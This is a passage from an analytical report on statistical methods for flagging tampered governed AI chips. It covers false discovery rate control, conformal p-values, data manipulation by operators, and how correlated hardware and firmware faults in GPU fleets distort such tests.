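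The false share of flagged chips varies less from round to round when more chips are flagged. In the illustrative fleet, with 841 flags per round and independent errors, the false share would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If the fleet had only 10 tampered chips, BH would typically flag about four chips. In most rounds none of these flags would be false, but in others one would be, making the false share 25%. The average over rounds would be 10%, though hardly any single round would have a false share of 10%.

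If nobody has tampered with any chip, every flag is false. The false share is then 0% when BH flags nothing and 100% when it flags anything, so the FDR equals the chance of flagging at least one chip, which is the family-wise error rate. With *q* = 10% and daily rounds, BH would still flag chips in a fleet with no tampering on about 37 days a year, usually one chip at a time.

Benjamini and Hochberg considered limiting the share of false flags only among rounds that flag something, which is the share an inspector holding a list would want to know. No procedure can do this, because if every chip is honest, every flag is false, however strict the limits. An inspector who receives one flag after months of rounds with none therefore can't conclude that it is 90% likely to be real. A list of 800 flags is stronger evidence that some chips are dishonest, because an honest fleet would almost never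 produce one.

### Sensors that only answer yes or no

BH works by ranking p-values, but the failures of a pass-or-fail test such as attestation can't be ranked because they all have the same p-value. If honest chips fail once in 1,000 attempts, that p-value is 0.001. BH flags the failures only if the limit *iq*/*N* reaches 0.001, which in the illustrative fleet with *q* = 10% happens at *i* = 100,000. So BH will flag nothing until 100,000 chips have failed, and then it will flag all of them at once.

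Even if all 1,000 tampered chips failed along with the usual 10,000 or so honest ones, there would be only about 11,000 failures, and BH would flag none of them. This is the right result, since 91% of those flags would be false. About 90,000 chips would have to be tampered with before there were enough failures for BH to flag them.

A yes-or-no sensor can still be useful if it is accurate enough. If it caught all 1,000 tampered chips, BH at 10% would flag the chips that fail once the false alarm rate fell to about 1 in 90,000. Repeating the test may not achieve that rate, because a chip whose firmware has no matching reference file will fail the second attempt for the same reason as the first. If the two failures were independent, an untampered chip would fail both tests only once in a million tries.

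It is better to keep a sensor's full measurement than to reduce it to a pass or a fail. The measurement might be how much the electrical resistance of the mesh around an enclosure has changed, or how many milliseconds late a reply was. Missed check-ins can also be counted, so that a chip that has missed 30 ranks above one that has missed 2. If the designers of a governed chip report only the verdict, the people testing the fleet can't recover the ranking afterwards.

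### Calibrating p-values on known-good chips

All of this assumes that the tester can turn a score into a correct p-value, which requires knowing the distribution of honest chips' scores, called the null distribution. *False Discovery Rate Control* treats most of the theorem's limitations as minor in practice but describes the choice of null distribution as crucial. A bell curve fitted to ordinary readings is unreliable at p-values of a few in a million.

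The alternative is to compare each chip with a reference set of chips known to be untampered. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyze this for the general problem of spotting outliers. If the reference set has *n* chips, the conformal p-value of a new chip is

p = (1 + number of reference chips scoring at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

If 4 of 999 reference chips score at least as high as the new chip, the new chip's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. If the new chip is honest and comes from the same population as the reference chips, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the p-value is correct whatever the distribution of scores. The score can come from any method, including a machine-learning model that nobody fully understands.

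Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same reference set. If the reference chips happen to score unusually low, every new chip looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that this form of dependence doesn't break BH, but it does break some other methods, including Fisher's method, a common way to combine many p-values into one test of a whole group. Their large-sample formula implies that a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 31% when 10 million chips are tested against a million reference chips. They also provide a correction for this.

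The number of reference chips is a bigger obstacle. With *n* reference chips, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). Bonferroni at 5% would need p-values as small as 5 in a billion, which would take 200 million reference chips, 20 times the size of the illustrative fleet. BH needs far fewer. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) gives a rule of thumb of *n* ≈ *N*/(*qk*), where *k* is the number of tampered chips that BH could detect if the exact distribution of honest chips' scores were known. For the illustrative fleet, *k* is about 757 and the rule gives roughly 130,000 reference chips. If only one tampered chip were detectable, it would give 100 million.

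If the reference set is smaller than this, detection can drop abruptly to zero. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, about as many as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors. The smallest p-value is then about 1 in 100,000, and BH would flag chips with that p-value only if at least 1,000 chips outscored the entire reference set. Usually only about 800 would, so BH would flag nothing. With a million reference chips, 100 such chips would be enough.

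A million chips is a tenth of the fleet, and someone would have to vouch for each one. Taking ten readings from each of 100,000 chips can't replace taking one from each of a million, because readings from the same chip resemble each other. The reference chips also have to run in the same conditions as the rest of the fleet. Temperature and a single fan shifted sensor readings considerably in published experiments, so readings from a cool laboratory are a poor guide to a rack at full load.

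The guarantee also averages over all the reference sets the tester might have drawn, but a real tester has only one. Only about eight chips in a reference set of a million would exceed the fleet's cut-off of 8.4 in a million, and a number that small varies a lot by chance. Based on the distribution Bates and colleagues give, the real false alarm rate at a fixed cut-off of that size would typically differ from the intended rate by about a third. An unlucky tester might flag 110 honest chips in a round instead of 84, and would keep doing so every round until someone replaced the reference set.

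Bates and colleagues propose a stricter version whose p-values are valid for at least a chosen share of testers, say 90%. It makes the smallest p-value about 4.6 times as large. In the illustrative fleet, BH would then need 460 chips that each outscore all million reference chips. Typically nearly 600 would, so the stricter version is still workable.

Some of the "known-good" chips may be bad. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this normally makes the test too conservative. Tampered chips in the reference set tend to have high scores, so new chips with high scores look more ordinary. This reduces both the number of false alarms and the test's power.

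In a fleet where tampering is rare, BH could lose all its power to detect it. If the tester drew a million reference chips at random from the illustrative fleet, about 100 of them would be tampered. The reference set would then have the same share of high scorers as the fleet, and BH would detect nothing unusual.

As a remedy, Bashari and colleagues propose inspecting a limited number of the highest scorers in the reference set and removing only those that inspectors confirm to be bad. Deleting the highest scorers without inspection would also remove some honest chips. Honest chips elsewhere in the fleet would then look suspicious, and the false alarm rate would rise above the intended level. In the example, inspecting the 100 highest-scoring reference chips would find about 81 of the 100 tampered ones, and the remaining 19 score too low to affect the cut-off much. A hundred careful inspections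 could therefore make a reference set of a million chips usable.

Bashari and colleagues' reassuring result assumes that nobody planted the bad items deliberately. If an operator supplied the reference chips and wanted to undermine the test, the error could go in either direction.

### When operators control the data

The BH guarantee holds whatever scores the tampered chips get, but it assumes that no one has altered the honest chips' p-values. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) found that changing very few scores between measurement and the BH test, in some conditions only one, can push the average false share far above *q*. They showed this mathematically, in simulations and on a set of credit card transactions.

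BH is most fragile when it would otherwise flag few items and the real signals are weak. It is much sturdier when it flags many items or when the real cases score well apart from the rest. The illustrative fleet is fairly robust because its tampered chips score 5 on average and one altered score can do little to a list of 841 flags. A fleet with 10 tampered chips and only four flags is more vulnerable. Unfortunately, a regulator would hope for a fleet like the second, because tampering there is rare.

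The threat is realistic for governed chips because the operator also runs the building, the network and often the software that relays the readings. An operator has little to gain from making its own compliant chips look non-compliant, except perhaps to use up inspectors' time before they reach the non-compliant ones. But BH applies one cut-off to the whole family, so a change in one operator's data can affect which chips are flagged at another's sites. An attacker would gain more from false flags on a competitor's chips, or from so many false flags that the regulator stops trusting the system.

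Chen and colleagues only advise caution where safety or security is at stake. Several safeguards follow from how BH works, though nobody appears to have tested them on governed chips.

The most direct way to stop an operator from altering sensor readings unnoticed is to have the chips sign them. A chip that already signs a statement about its firmware could sign its readings too, and the tester could compute the p-values on its own machines. The operator could still withhold a reading, but the tester would treat a missing reading as a signal in itself. Signing doesn't prevent someone from physically disturbing the sensor.

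An attacker can better choose which scores to alter if they know the other scores and the cut-off. If all operators have to submit their signed readings before the tester publishes anything about the round, the attacker has to guess.

The tester can also put a ceiling on the cut-off, for example by never flagging a chip with a p-value above 10 in a million, whatever BH allows. This would change nothing in an ordinary round of the illustrative fleet, where BH's cut-off is already 8.4 in a million. If someone manipulated the round, the ceiling would keep flags on honest chips with unaltered readings to an average of at most 100. That would still be far too many if only a handful of chips had been tampered with, so a ceiling limits the damage but does not restore the guarantee.

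The tester can also rerun BH with each operator's chips left out in turn. If flags at other operators' sites vanish when one operator's data are left out, they depended on that operator. This could happen without anyone manipulating the test, since a group of truly tampered chips also loosens the limits for everyone else. Either way, the chips that drop off the list have weak evidence of their own, and an inspector should first look at the operator whose data put them there.

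## Why do benign faults arrive in groups?

BH's guarantee relies on independence, which is unrealistic in a data center because chips share circuit boards, power, cooling, buildings and software. A common-cause fault is one event that produces signals on many chips at once.

How many chips such a fault affects depends on what they share. The table uses the illustrative fleet. Its last column is an inference from how each mechanism works, because the fault records come from ordinary clusters, not governed ones.

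| What the chips share | Chips within reach | Typical innocent event | Tamper signal it would imitate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A machine | 4 to 8 | One GPU or link fails and the machine restarts | Missed check-ins |
| A rack | 72 | A switch, power supply or cooling loop fails | Missed check-ins, shifted enclosure readings |
| A site | 100,000 | Power cut, network fault | Missed check-ins, late location replies |
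| A production batch or model | Thousands to millions | Inaccurate sensor, design flaw | Odd sensor readings, wrong results |
| A firmware or driver version | Up to 10 million, across operators | Bad update | Failed attestation, missed check-ins |

### One machine: the Delta study

The most detailed public record of how faults spread inside a machine comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Delta's error logs. The first version covers 1,168 Nvidia GPUs over 855 days. A revised version, which also appeared at a conference as *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the A40s, covers 1,056 GPUs and follows the A100s for 895 days. Some counts differ a lot between the versions.

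A faulty GPU often logs the same message repeatedly. Cui and colleagues counted identical messages from the same GPU as one error if each came within five seconds of the one before. A shorter window left more duplicates, and a longer one hardly changed the totals. To trace how errors spread, they looked for another error within five seconds of the first, on the same GPU or another GPU in the same machine. This timing suggests that the first error caused the second but doesn't prove it. The method looks only within each machine, so it can't show faults spreading through a rack.

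GPUs in one machine exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. The first version says in one passage that 16% of NVLink errors involved two or more GPUs and in another that 14% did, and it counts 35 errors that hit all eight GPUs in a machine. The revised version reports 1,922 NVLink errors on A100s, of which 801, or 42%, spread to at least one other GPU and 1,121 stayed on one. Those two counts sum to the total, so 42% is the safer figure for A100s. If the 1,922 errors had struck GPUs independently and at random, we would expect about 0.002 coincidences between GPUs in the whole record.

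Repairing one GPU can also make healthy GPUs in the same machine miss check-ins. In one incident on Delta, a single A100 stopped responding, and engineers had to wait for the other jobs on the machine to finish before they could restart it. The machine was unavailable for 23 hours, so every other GPU in it could have missed a daily check-in despite working normally. A GPU that "falls off the bus", meaning that its own computer can no longer reach it, has a similar effect because the usual remedy is to restart the whole machine. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) lists 69 GPU incidents at the German computing center GWDG, and 24 were of this kind.

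Cui and colleagues put the availability of Delta's A100 machines at about 99.4%, or nine minutes of downtime a day. At that rate, about 60,000 chips in the illustrative fleet would miss a check-in held at a single fixed moment. Allowing a day or two to respond would remove many of these false alarms, but not those from 23-hour repairs that run past the deadline.

### Racks and sites

The machines in a rack usually reach the rest of the data center through a switch at the top of the rack. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes production figures from Alibaba. Each month, 0.051% of these switches crash or have a critical error, and 0.057% of the links between a switch and a network card fail.

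Suppose each rack in the illustrative fleet had one switch and each chip had one link. Link failures would then silence about 5,700 chips a month, one at a time. Switch failures would silence about 5,100, in 71 groups of 72, and each would look as though someone had unplugged a rack. Alibaba avoids most of these group outages by connecting each machine to two switches, and a regulator could reasonably ask for the same.

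The AI developer Reflection found that failures of NVSwitch, the chip that routes traffic between GPUs, caused most of the NVLink faults in its cluster (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, NVLink connects all the GPUs, so a bad switch could disturb more chips there than it would on Delta.

Cooling also groups faults, but more slowly. The classic evidence comes from Titan, an older American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs. *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025) cites earlier work that found that the lifespans of Titan's GPUs varied systematically with their position relative to the cooling. On a governed rack, uneven cooling could also shift the readings of enclosure sensors, which drifted with temperature in the laboratory tests.

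Power problems are the best-documented cause of site-wide faults. Reflection reports several power events that made its entire GPU fleet unusable. Delta had eight system-wide outages, including one from a power event linked to a tornado. A power cut at one site of the illustrative fleet would cause 100,000 missed check-ins, which is 100 times the number of tampered chips in the whole fleet. When the power returned, every machine would restart and apply any pending firmware changes, so many attestations could then fail.

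Small trials can miss site-wide faults. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, in 63 machines, that trained a language model. A storage bottleneck appeared when 60 machines ran together but not in tests on two to four. A tamper test calibrated on a few racks of known-good chips would have the same problem, because its reference readings would not include faults that appear only at full scale.

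### Production batches and firmware versions

Chips of the same model share flaws wherever they are, and the clearest public cases involve a model or a generation rather than a single batch. Nvidia disclosed in its release notes for the 580-series driver that inaccurate sensors in certain versions of the B200 had made idle chips incorrectly report a power constraint. A regulator who used power readings to check what a chip was doing would have seen strange values from many honest customers at once. In notes for the older 535-series driver, Nvidia warned that one instruction could intermittently give wrong results on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Nvidia's own libraries did not use that instruction, so the error would have affected only operators whose own code used it.

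Software faults can spread the furthest because different operators run the same software. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) follows a network card that Meta designed and installed across its data centers. Over ten months, two problems caused about 60% of repairs to the card, a bug in starting machines over the network and a bad interaction with a switch in the rack. Unplanned unavailability fell from 9.11% to 0.74% over six months, mostly because the fix for the startup bug reached the whole fleet. It rose again when the fleet tripled in size and the problem with the switch appeared, until a firmware update fixed it.

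A machine that can't start can't check in, so about one machine in eleven would have been missing from a check-in system in the early months. A new governance mechanism might well go through a similar period, just when regulators would be watching it most closely.

The best documented case of an update that changed integrity measurements comes from ordinary PCs. Many PCs contain a security chip that records a fingerprint of each stage of startup. One of these records, PCR7, covers the settings and certificates of Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to start the machine. BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, releases its key only if the fingerprint matches the value it stored earlier. Otherwise, the user has to type in a recovery key. Attestation also works by comparing measurements with expected values.

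Secure Boot's certificates began to expire in June 2026, and most Windows devices were due to receive new ones automatically, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process*. During the changeover, HP acknowledged that a batch of its April 2026 firmware updates could corrupt PCR7 measurements. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reports that affected machines required the recovery key at every restart until the certificate change was complete. In July a Microsoft employee told administrators that some manufacturers' firmware could trigger recovery wrongly and that this was outside Microsoft's control.

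On governed chips, a fault like HP's would be hard to tell from tampering. The firmware would produce a fingerprint that nobody had intended, so no reference file would match it. The affected HP machines belonged to many unrelated customers who had only installed an official update. If an update reached 1% of the illustrative fleet in one day and corrupted the measurement on 1 in 100 of those chips, it would cause 1,000 failed attestations, as many as there are tampered chips in the fleet.

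For an earlier round of Secure Boot changes, Microsoft told administrators in *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* to try the change on one device of each type before deploying it widely. A regulator could require the same of firmware for governed chips, and could ask manufacturers to announce updates in advance. If a cluster of failures then started on a release date, the update would be an obvious possible cause. An attacker could also wait for a release date to tamper with chips, so announcements would help to explain a group of failures but wouldn't rule out tampering.

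### How often would this happen?

The GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on Nvidia's GPUs that takes over some of the driver's work, was the most fault-prone hardware component in the first version of the Delta study. A GSP error means that this processor has stopped responding to the driver. Cui and colleagues found that more than 99% of these errors recurred or left the GPU unusable. Almost all occurred with no earlier error as a warning. To an outside party, such a chip would probably look as if it had stopped checking in.

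The first version reports 2,136 GSP errors over 855 days on 848 GPUs of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and A40. That is about 3 errors per 1,000 GPU-days. If each error counted as a tamper signal, the illustrative fleet would have about 29,000 signals a day. The next table repeats the calculation with the revised Delta counts and with Lablup's cluster.

| Record | GPUs | Days | GSP errors | Errors per 1,000 GPU-days | Scaled to 10 million chips, per day |
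| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delta, first version, Ampere | 848 | 855 | 2,136 | 2.9 | 29,000 |
| Delta, revised version, A100 | 448 | 895 | 3,857 | 9.6 | 96,000 |
| Delta, revised version, H100 | 608 | 146 | 3 | 0.034 | 340 |
| Lablup, B200 | 504 | 55 | 1 | 0.036 | 360 |

The two Ampere rows come from the same supercomputer, but the revised version has almost twice as many errors on about half as many GPUs. Either the additional 40 days had exceptionally many errors or the counting method changed. In any case, 29,000 is not a precise estimate even for the chips it came from.

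The GSP error figures for the two newer generations are about a hundredth of the first Delta figure. Cui and colleagues credit better drivers and, in Delta's H100s, a design that packages the GPU tightly with its main processor. But these two rows are based on four errors in total. Allowing for chance, the H100 figure could be anywhere from about 70 to 1,000 a day, and the B200 figure from about 9 to 2,000.

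Heavier workloads could push the rate up again. Delta's engineers noticed that GSP errors tended to accompany heavy machine-learning benchmarks. About three quarters of the jobs on Delta used a single GPU, and its A100s were busy only about half the time. A fleet that trained large models around the clock would work its chips much harder.

Operators can also change the rate themselves. Amazon's cloud division recommends switching the GSP off for stability, but an operator of governed chips might not be free to do that if the governance mechanism relied on the GSP. Monitoring can also trigger faults. The 580-series release notes include a fix for a rare GSP timeout on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) that either a workload or monitoring software could set off. A governed fleet would run monitoring software all the time, so a bug like this could make the checks themselves produce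 fault signals.

Broader failure counts agree better with each other. Lablup recorded 17 failures of all kinds in 55 days, which scales to about 6,100 a day in the illustrative fleet. Meta's training run for Llama 3 in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, which scales to at least 4,700 a day. Lablup also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the size of one illustrative site, would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which scales to 4,800 a day for the fleet.

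Most of these failures would not look like tampering. In a breakdown of failures at ByteDance that Lablup reproduces, memory errors were the largest category, at 38.9%. Lost network cards, GPUs that dropped out and unreachable machines, the failures that would cause missed check-ins, together made up 13.7%. Applying this share to the daily totals gives roughly 600 to 900 machines or chips missing check-ins each day. This estimate is crude because it combines one company's mix of faults with other companies' rates, but it is far above the 10 false alarms a day that a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million would produce from noise alone.

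### Space, time and a few bad units

Faults can cluster among GPUs that are close together physically or in the machine's internal network. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) compares these two kinds of distance using seven years of failure records from Titan. Both matter because the job scheduler determines which GPUs heat up, while the heat escapes through nearby hardware. Two GPUs in different cabinets might therefore fail alike because they worked on the same job, a connection that a tester who looked only at a floor plan would miss.

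Faults can cluster in time even when the chips are far apart. The Secure Boot changeover is one example, since the expiry date was the same everywhere. Another is a driver bug that made Nvidia's command-line monitoring tool hang after about 66 days without a restart. Machines that had restarted on the same day would have hung on the same day, even on different continents. Bursts from a single chip are also clusters in time. Cui and colleagues' merging rule reduces an hour of repeated messages to one error, while a system that checked the chip every 30 seconds would have recorded failures throughout the hour.

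A small number of bad units can also produce most of the signals. In the first version of the Delta study, one GPU produced 99% of the uncontained memory errors, which the GPU fails to confine to the program that hit them. When Cui and colleagues left out the worst GPUs for each type of error, the average time between errors on a machine rose from 67 hours to 190. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a training run. Operators repeatedly excluded two of the three because they had become slow, which need not produce an error code.

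Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error, follows the same pattern. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) examined chips with defects that manufacturing tests had missed, and found that the same chips kept making mistakes. Defective AI accelerators had a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking. A regulator who retested a chip with this error rate for a day would have about a 2% chance of catching another error, and might conclude that the first alarm was a fluke.

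Silent corruption would matter most if a governance mechanism reran part of an operator's work and compared the results. A wrong answer from a defective chip would then look like a false declaration about what the chip had been doing. In the Llama 3 run, silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, or about six.

The errors themselves can look deliberate. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an Nvidia data-center GPU, using more than three million simulator-hours and 63 small test programs. About half of the corrupted values were zeros. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number", the values that simple software checks look for. The errors also recurred at regular intervals in memory, because a GPU sends many parallel calculations through the same circuits. The simulation did not measure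 how often such errors happen in real fleets.

Tampering could produce any of these patterns. If the 1,000 tampered chips in the illustrative fleet filled fourteen neighboring racks, they would look like a cooling or power problem. If an operator installed modified firmware everywhere on one night, the result would look like a bad update. A few tampered chips scattered across the fleet would look like chronic bad units, because they would keep failing while the chips around them passed. The pattern of failures can therefore help investigators choose which explanation to check first, but it can't rule out tampering.

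Checking can take weeks. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 72,550 repair tickets from four years of one AI platform at a very large operator. In 49% of them, the fault had crossed from one layer to another, for example from hardware into firmware or management software. Tickets confined to one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, and those involving all four layers took 36.5 days. The operator's own engineers did this work, with full access to the machines and no reason to suspect sabotage. If the Chip Security Act becomes law with the March wording, Commerce will have to decide whether five weeks is a "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism.

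## What does correlation do to the tests?

Shared faults leave the average number of false flags unchanged but concentrate the flags in a few rounds. They are a bigger problem for tests that pool readings from many chips. The designer of such a test has to calculate how often a group of honest chips would look suspicious by chance, and a calculation that assumes the readings are independent can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

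### A rack that fails together

Suppose a regulator treats a rack as suspicious when three or more of its 72 chips fail a daily test, and each chip has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If false alarms are independent across chips, an honest rack has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of three or more failures on a given day. The fleet's 139,000 racks would then produce about 8 false alarms a day.

Suppose that half of each chip's false alarms have a shared cause. Once in 1,000 days, something like a failing coolant pump sets off false alarms on about half the chips in the rack. Each chip also raises a false alarm on its own once in 2,000 days. Each chip still has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and the rack still averages 0.072 false flags a day. But the probability of three or more flags is now about 1 in 1,000, or 18 times the calculated figure, and the regulator gets about 140 suspicious racks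 a day.

The error from assuming independence grows with the size of the failure cluster. If chips failed independently, the probability that 20 or more in one rack would fail on the same day would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, so such a cluster would look like proof of sabotage. With the shared fault, clusters this large occur about 139 times a day across the fleet.

The regulator could raise the limit, but about 43 of the 72 chips would have to fail before the event was as rare as three failures are under independence. With a limit that high, a rack with 30 tampered chips would pass.

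When errors are grouped, the same rack also has fewer days with at least one false flag, about 4% compared with 7% if the errors were independent. An operator who watched only a few racks for a few months could easily conclude that the test's false-flag rate was lower than stated.

### Common shocks and the variance factor

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long faced this problem, because a plant's safety depends on its backup pumps and generators not all failing at once. They use common-shock models, in which a unit can fail through a fault of its own or through a shock that strikes the whole group. In the simplest version, the beta-factor model, a shock disables every unit, and β is the share of a unit's failures that come from shocks. The binomial failure rate model is more flexible because each unit has some chance of surviving a shock. The rack above follows the binomial model,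 with a shock once in 1,000 days and an even chance of each chip being affected.

These models also give the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how similar the readings of chips in the same group are and usually lies between 0 and 1. When false alarms are rare, ρ is approximately the share of alarms caused by shocks multiplied by the chance that a shock sets off an alarm on a given chip. For the rack, ρ is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

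The correlation determines how much a group's total varies. For *m* independent readings, the variance of the total is *m* times the variance of one reading. If each pair of readings has correlation ρ, every one of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds some variance too, and the total's variance grows by the factor

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For the rack, the factor is 1 + 71 × 0.25, or about 19. Dividing *m* by the factor gives the number of independent readings that would carry as much information about the group's average. The table shows this effective number for a rack and a site.

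| ρ | Rack of 72 chips | Site of 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 71 | 9,100 |
| 0.001 | 67 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 42 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice between two chips, and it reduces the information from a rack by less than half. But at a site with 100,000 chips, it reduces the information to that of about 100 independent chips. The effective number of independent chips cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, however large the group is.

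Correlation can ruin a pooled test. Suppose a tester averages the scores of all the chips at a site and sets a limit of about 0.01 on the average, which independent honest chips would exceed once in 1,000 rounds. If ρ is actually 0.01, an honest site's average typically varies by about 0.1 in either direction, so it would exceed the limit in 46% of rounds. Tightening the limit to a nominal 1 in a million would only reduce that to 44%.

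A correct limit would be about 0.31. An attacker would have to tamper with roughly 6,000 of a site's chips to push its average that high, compared with about 200 to reach the limit that ignores correlation.

The correlation ρ alone does not fully describe a shared fault. A rack in which shocks caused a quarter of all alarms and tripped all 72 chips would also have ρ = 0.25, but its chance of three or more flags in a day would be only about a quarter as high. For rare events, the tester needs to know how often shocks occur and how many chips each one hits.

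Nobody has published either number for a governed fleet. A tester could estimate ρ within sites by measuring how much the averages of 100 honest sites vary. A disturbance that moved the whole fleet together would not show up in that comparison, so the tester would have to look at many rounds to find it.

### What the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent p-values. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS).

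PRDS holds if, for each honest chip taken one at a time, learning that the chip has a higher score never makes an outcome such as "at least 50 chips score above 4" less likely. The same must be true of every outcome that higher scores can bring about but never prevent. If the scores follow normal distributions and the tester looks only for high scores, PRDS holds as long as no honest chip has a negative correlation with any other chip. A shared fault that raises all the chips' scores together meets this condition, and BH then keeps the FDR at or below *q* however strong the correlation is.

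PRDS fails when one chip's score tends to fall as another's rises. That could happen among chips that share a fixed power budget, where one can draw more only if others draw less. The tester can also cause it by subtracting the rack's average from each chip's score to remove a shared disturbance. If the scores were otherwise independent, this would give every pair of chips in a rack of 72 a correlation of −1/71.

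Until this year, statisticians generally believed that BH also controlled the FDR for normally distributed scores with any correlations, provided the test was two-sided, meaning that it treated unusually high and unusually low readings alike. A sensor on a wire mesh might need such a test, since damage could move its reading either way. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this belief with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found. In it, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and one shared influence pushes their scores one way and the scores of the real effects the other way. BH at *q* = 1% then has an FDR above 1.04%.

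That is a tiny excess, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs worse cases. At *q* = 10%, the worst FDR is at least 12.1% for two-sided tests and at least 15.2% for one-sided tests. The relative excess grows without limit as *q* shrinks, though very slowly. In the one-sided construction, the honest chips' scores rise together as the real effects fall. A cooling fault would rarely produce that pattern on its own, but an attacker has some control over how tampered chips score.

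*The FDR-Linking Theorem* (2018) limits what the attacker can gain this way, because its upper bound on BH's FDR depends only on how the honest p-values relate to each other. If the honest chips alone meet a version of the positive dependence condition, the FDR is at most *q*(1 + ln(1/*q*)), whatever the tampered chips do. At *q* = 10% this comes to 33%. Positive dependence does not protect against the separate threat of altered data. Chen and colleagues' attack, which changed a few scores, also worked on conformal p-values, which satisfy PRDS.

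Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that BH keeps the FDR below *q* under any dependence if the tester runs it at *q* divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. For 10 million chips the sum is about 16.7, so a tester who wants an FDR of 10% has to run BH at 0.6%. In the illustrative fleet with independent errors, this stricter level reduces the number of tampered chips found from 757 to about 500.

This correction protects against dependence that may never occur. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the distribution behind a closely related worst case as "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that allow a smaller correction. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, proved that for normal scores whose correlations fade with distance, the FDR is at most *q* times a factor that doesn't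 grow with the number of tests. This holds for correlations of either sign, even if they fade very slowly.

Their theorem establishes how the FDR behaves as fleets grow, but it doesn't yet give a regulator a useful number. Shang and Guo calculated the factor for several cases with weak correlations. When nearly all the null hypotheses are true and *q* is 10%, the factor is just under 10, so the theorem guarantees only that the FDR will not exceed about 97%. The correlations in a fleet also might not fade with distance. A bad firmware build can reach chips on every continent, and if it runs on a fixed share of a growing fleet, no numbering of the chips will put the affected ones far apart.

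A tester that knows some or all of the correlations can do better. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) describes a version of BH that uses this knowledge to set a separate threshold for each hypothesis. It always makes at least as many discoveries as the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, and under positive dependence at least as many as BH. The illustrative fleet has about 50 trillion pairs of chips, so a tester would have to derive the correlations from a model of what the chips share.

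### How far one round can stray

All of these guarantees concern the average over many rounds, and under strong correlation almost no round is close to that average. In a hypothetical example, one disturbance affects the whole fleet, giving any two chips' scores a correlation of 0.1. The disturbance varies between rounds, but across rounds each honest chip's score still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All the correlations are positive, so BH's guarantee holds. The table shows one round at each of five levels of the disturbance, for BH at *q* = 10% and for BH with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction (BY).

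| Shared disturbance | Rounds at least this bad | BH: tampered chips found | BH: honest chips flagged | BY: tampered chips found | BY: honest chips flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 98% | 470 | under 1 | 200 | under 1 |
| Average | 50% | 760 | 27 | 500 | under 1 |
| 1 above | 16% | 870 | 160 | 650 | 6 |
| 2 above | 2% | 950 | 1,500 | 780 | 35 |
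| 3 above | 1 in 740 | 1,000 | 255,000 | 880 | 200 |

In a typical round, about 3% of BH's flags are false, but in the worst 2% of rounds, most are. About once in two years of daily testing, BH flags a quarter of a million honest chips. The share of false flags averages just under 10% over all rounds, as BH guarantees.

BH makes bad rounds worse than a fixed threshold would. When the disturbance lifts many honest scores, BH counts the extra high scores as discoveries and raises its p-value cut-off, which flags more honest chips. In the worst round of the table, a cut-off fixed at a p-value of 10 in a million would flag about 2,400 honest chips. A ceiling on the cut-off is therefore useful even if every operator is honest, and it also limits what a manipulated round can do. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction helps for the same reason, and protection against such rounds is a better argument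 for it than protection against the unusual distributions it was designed for.

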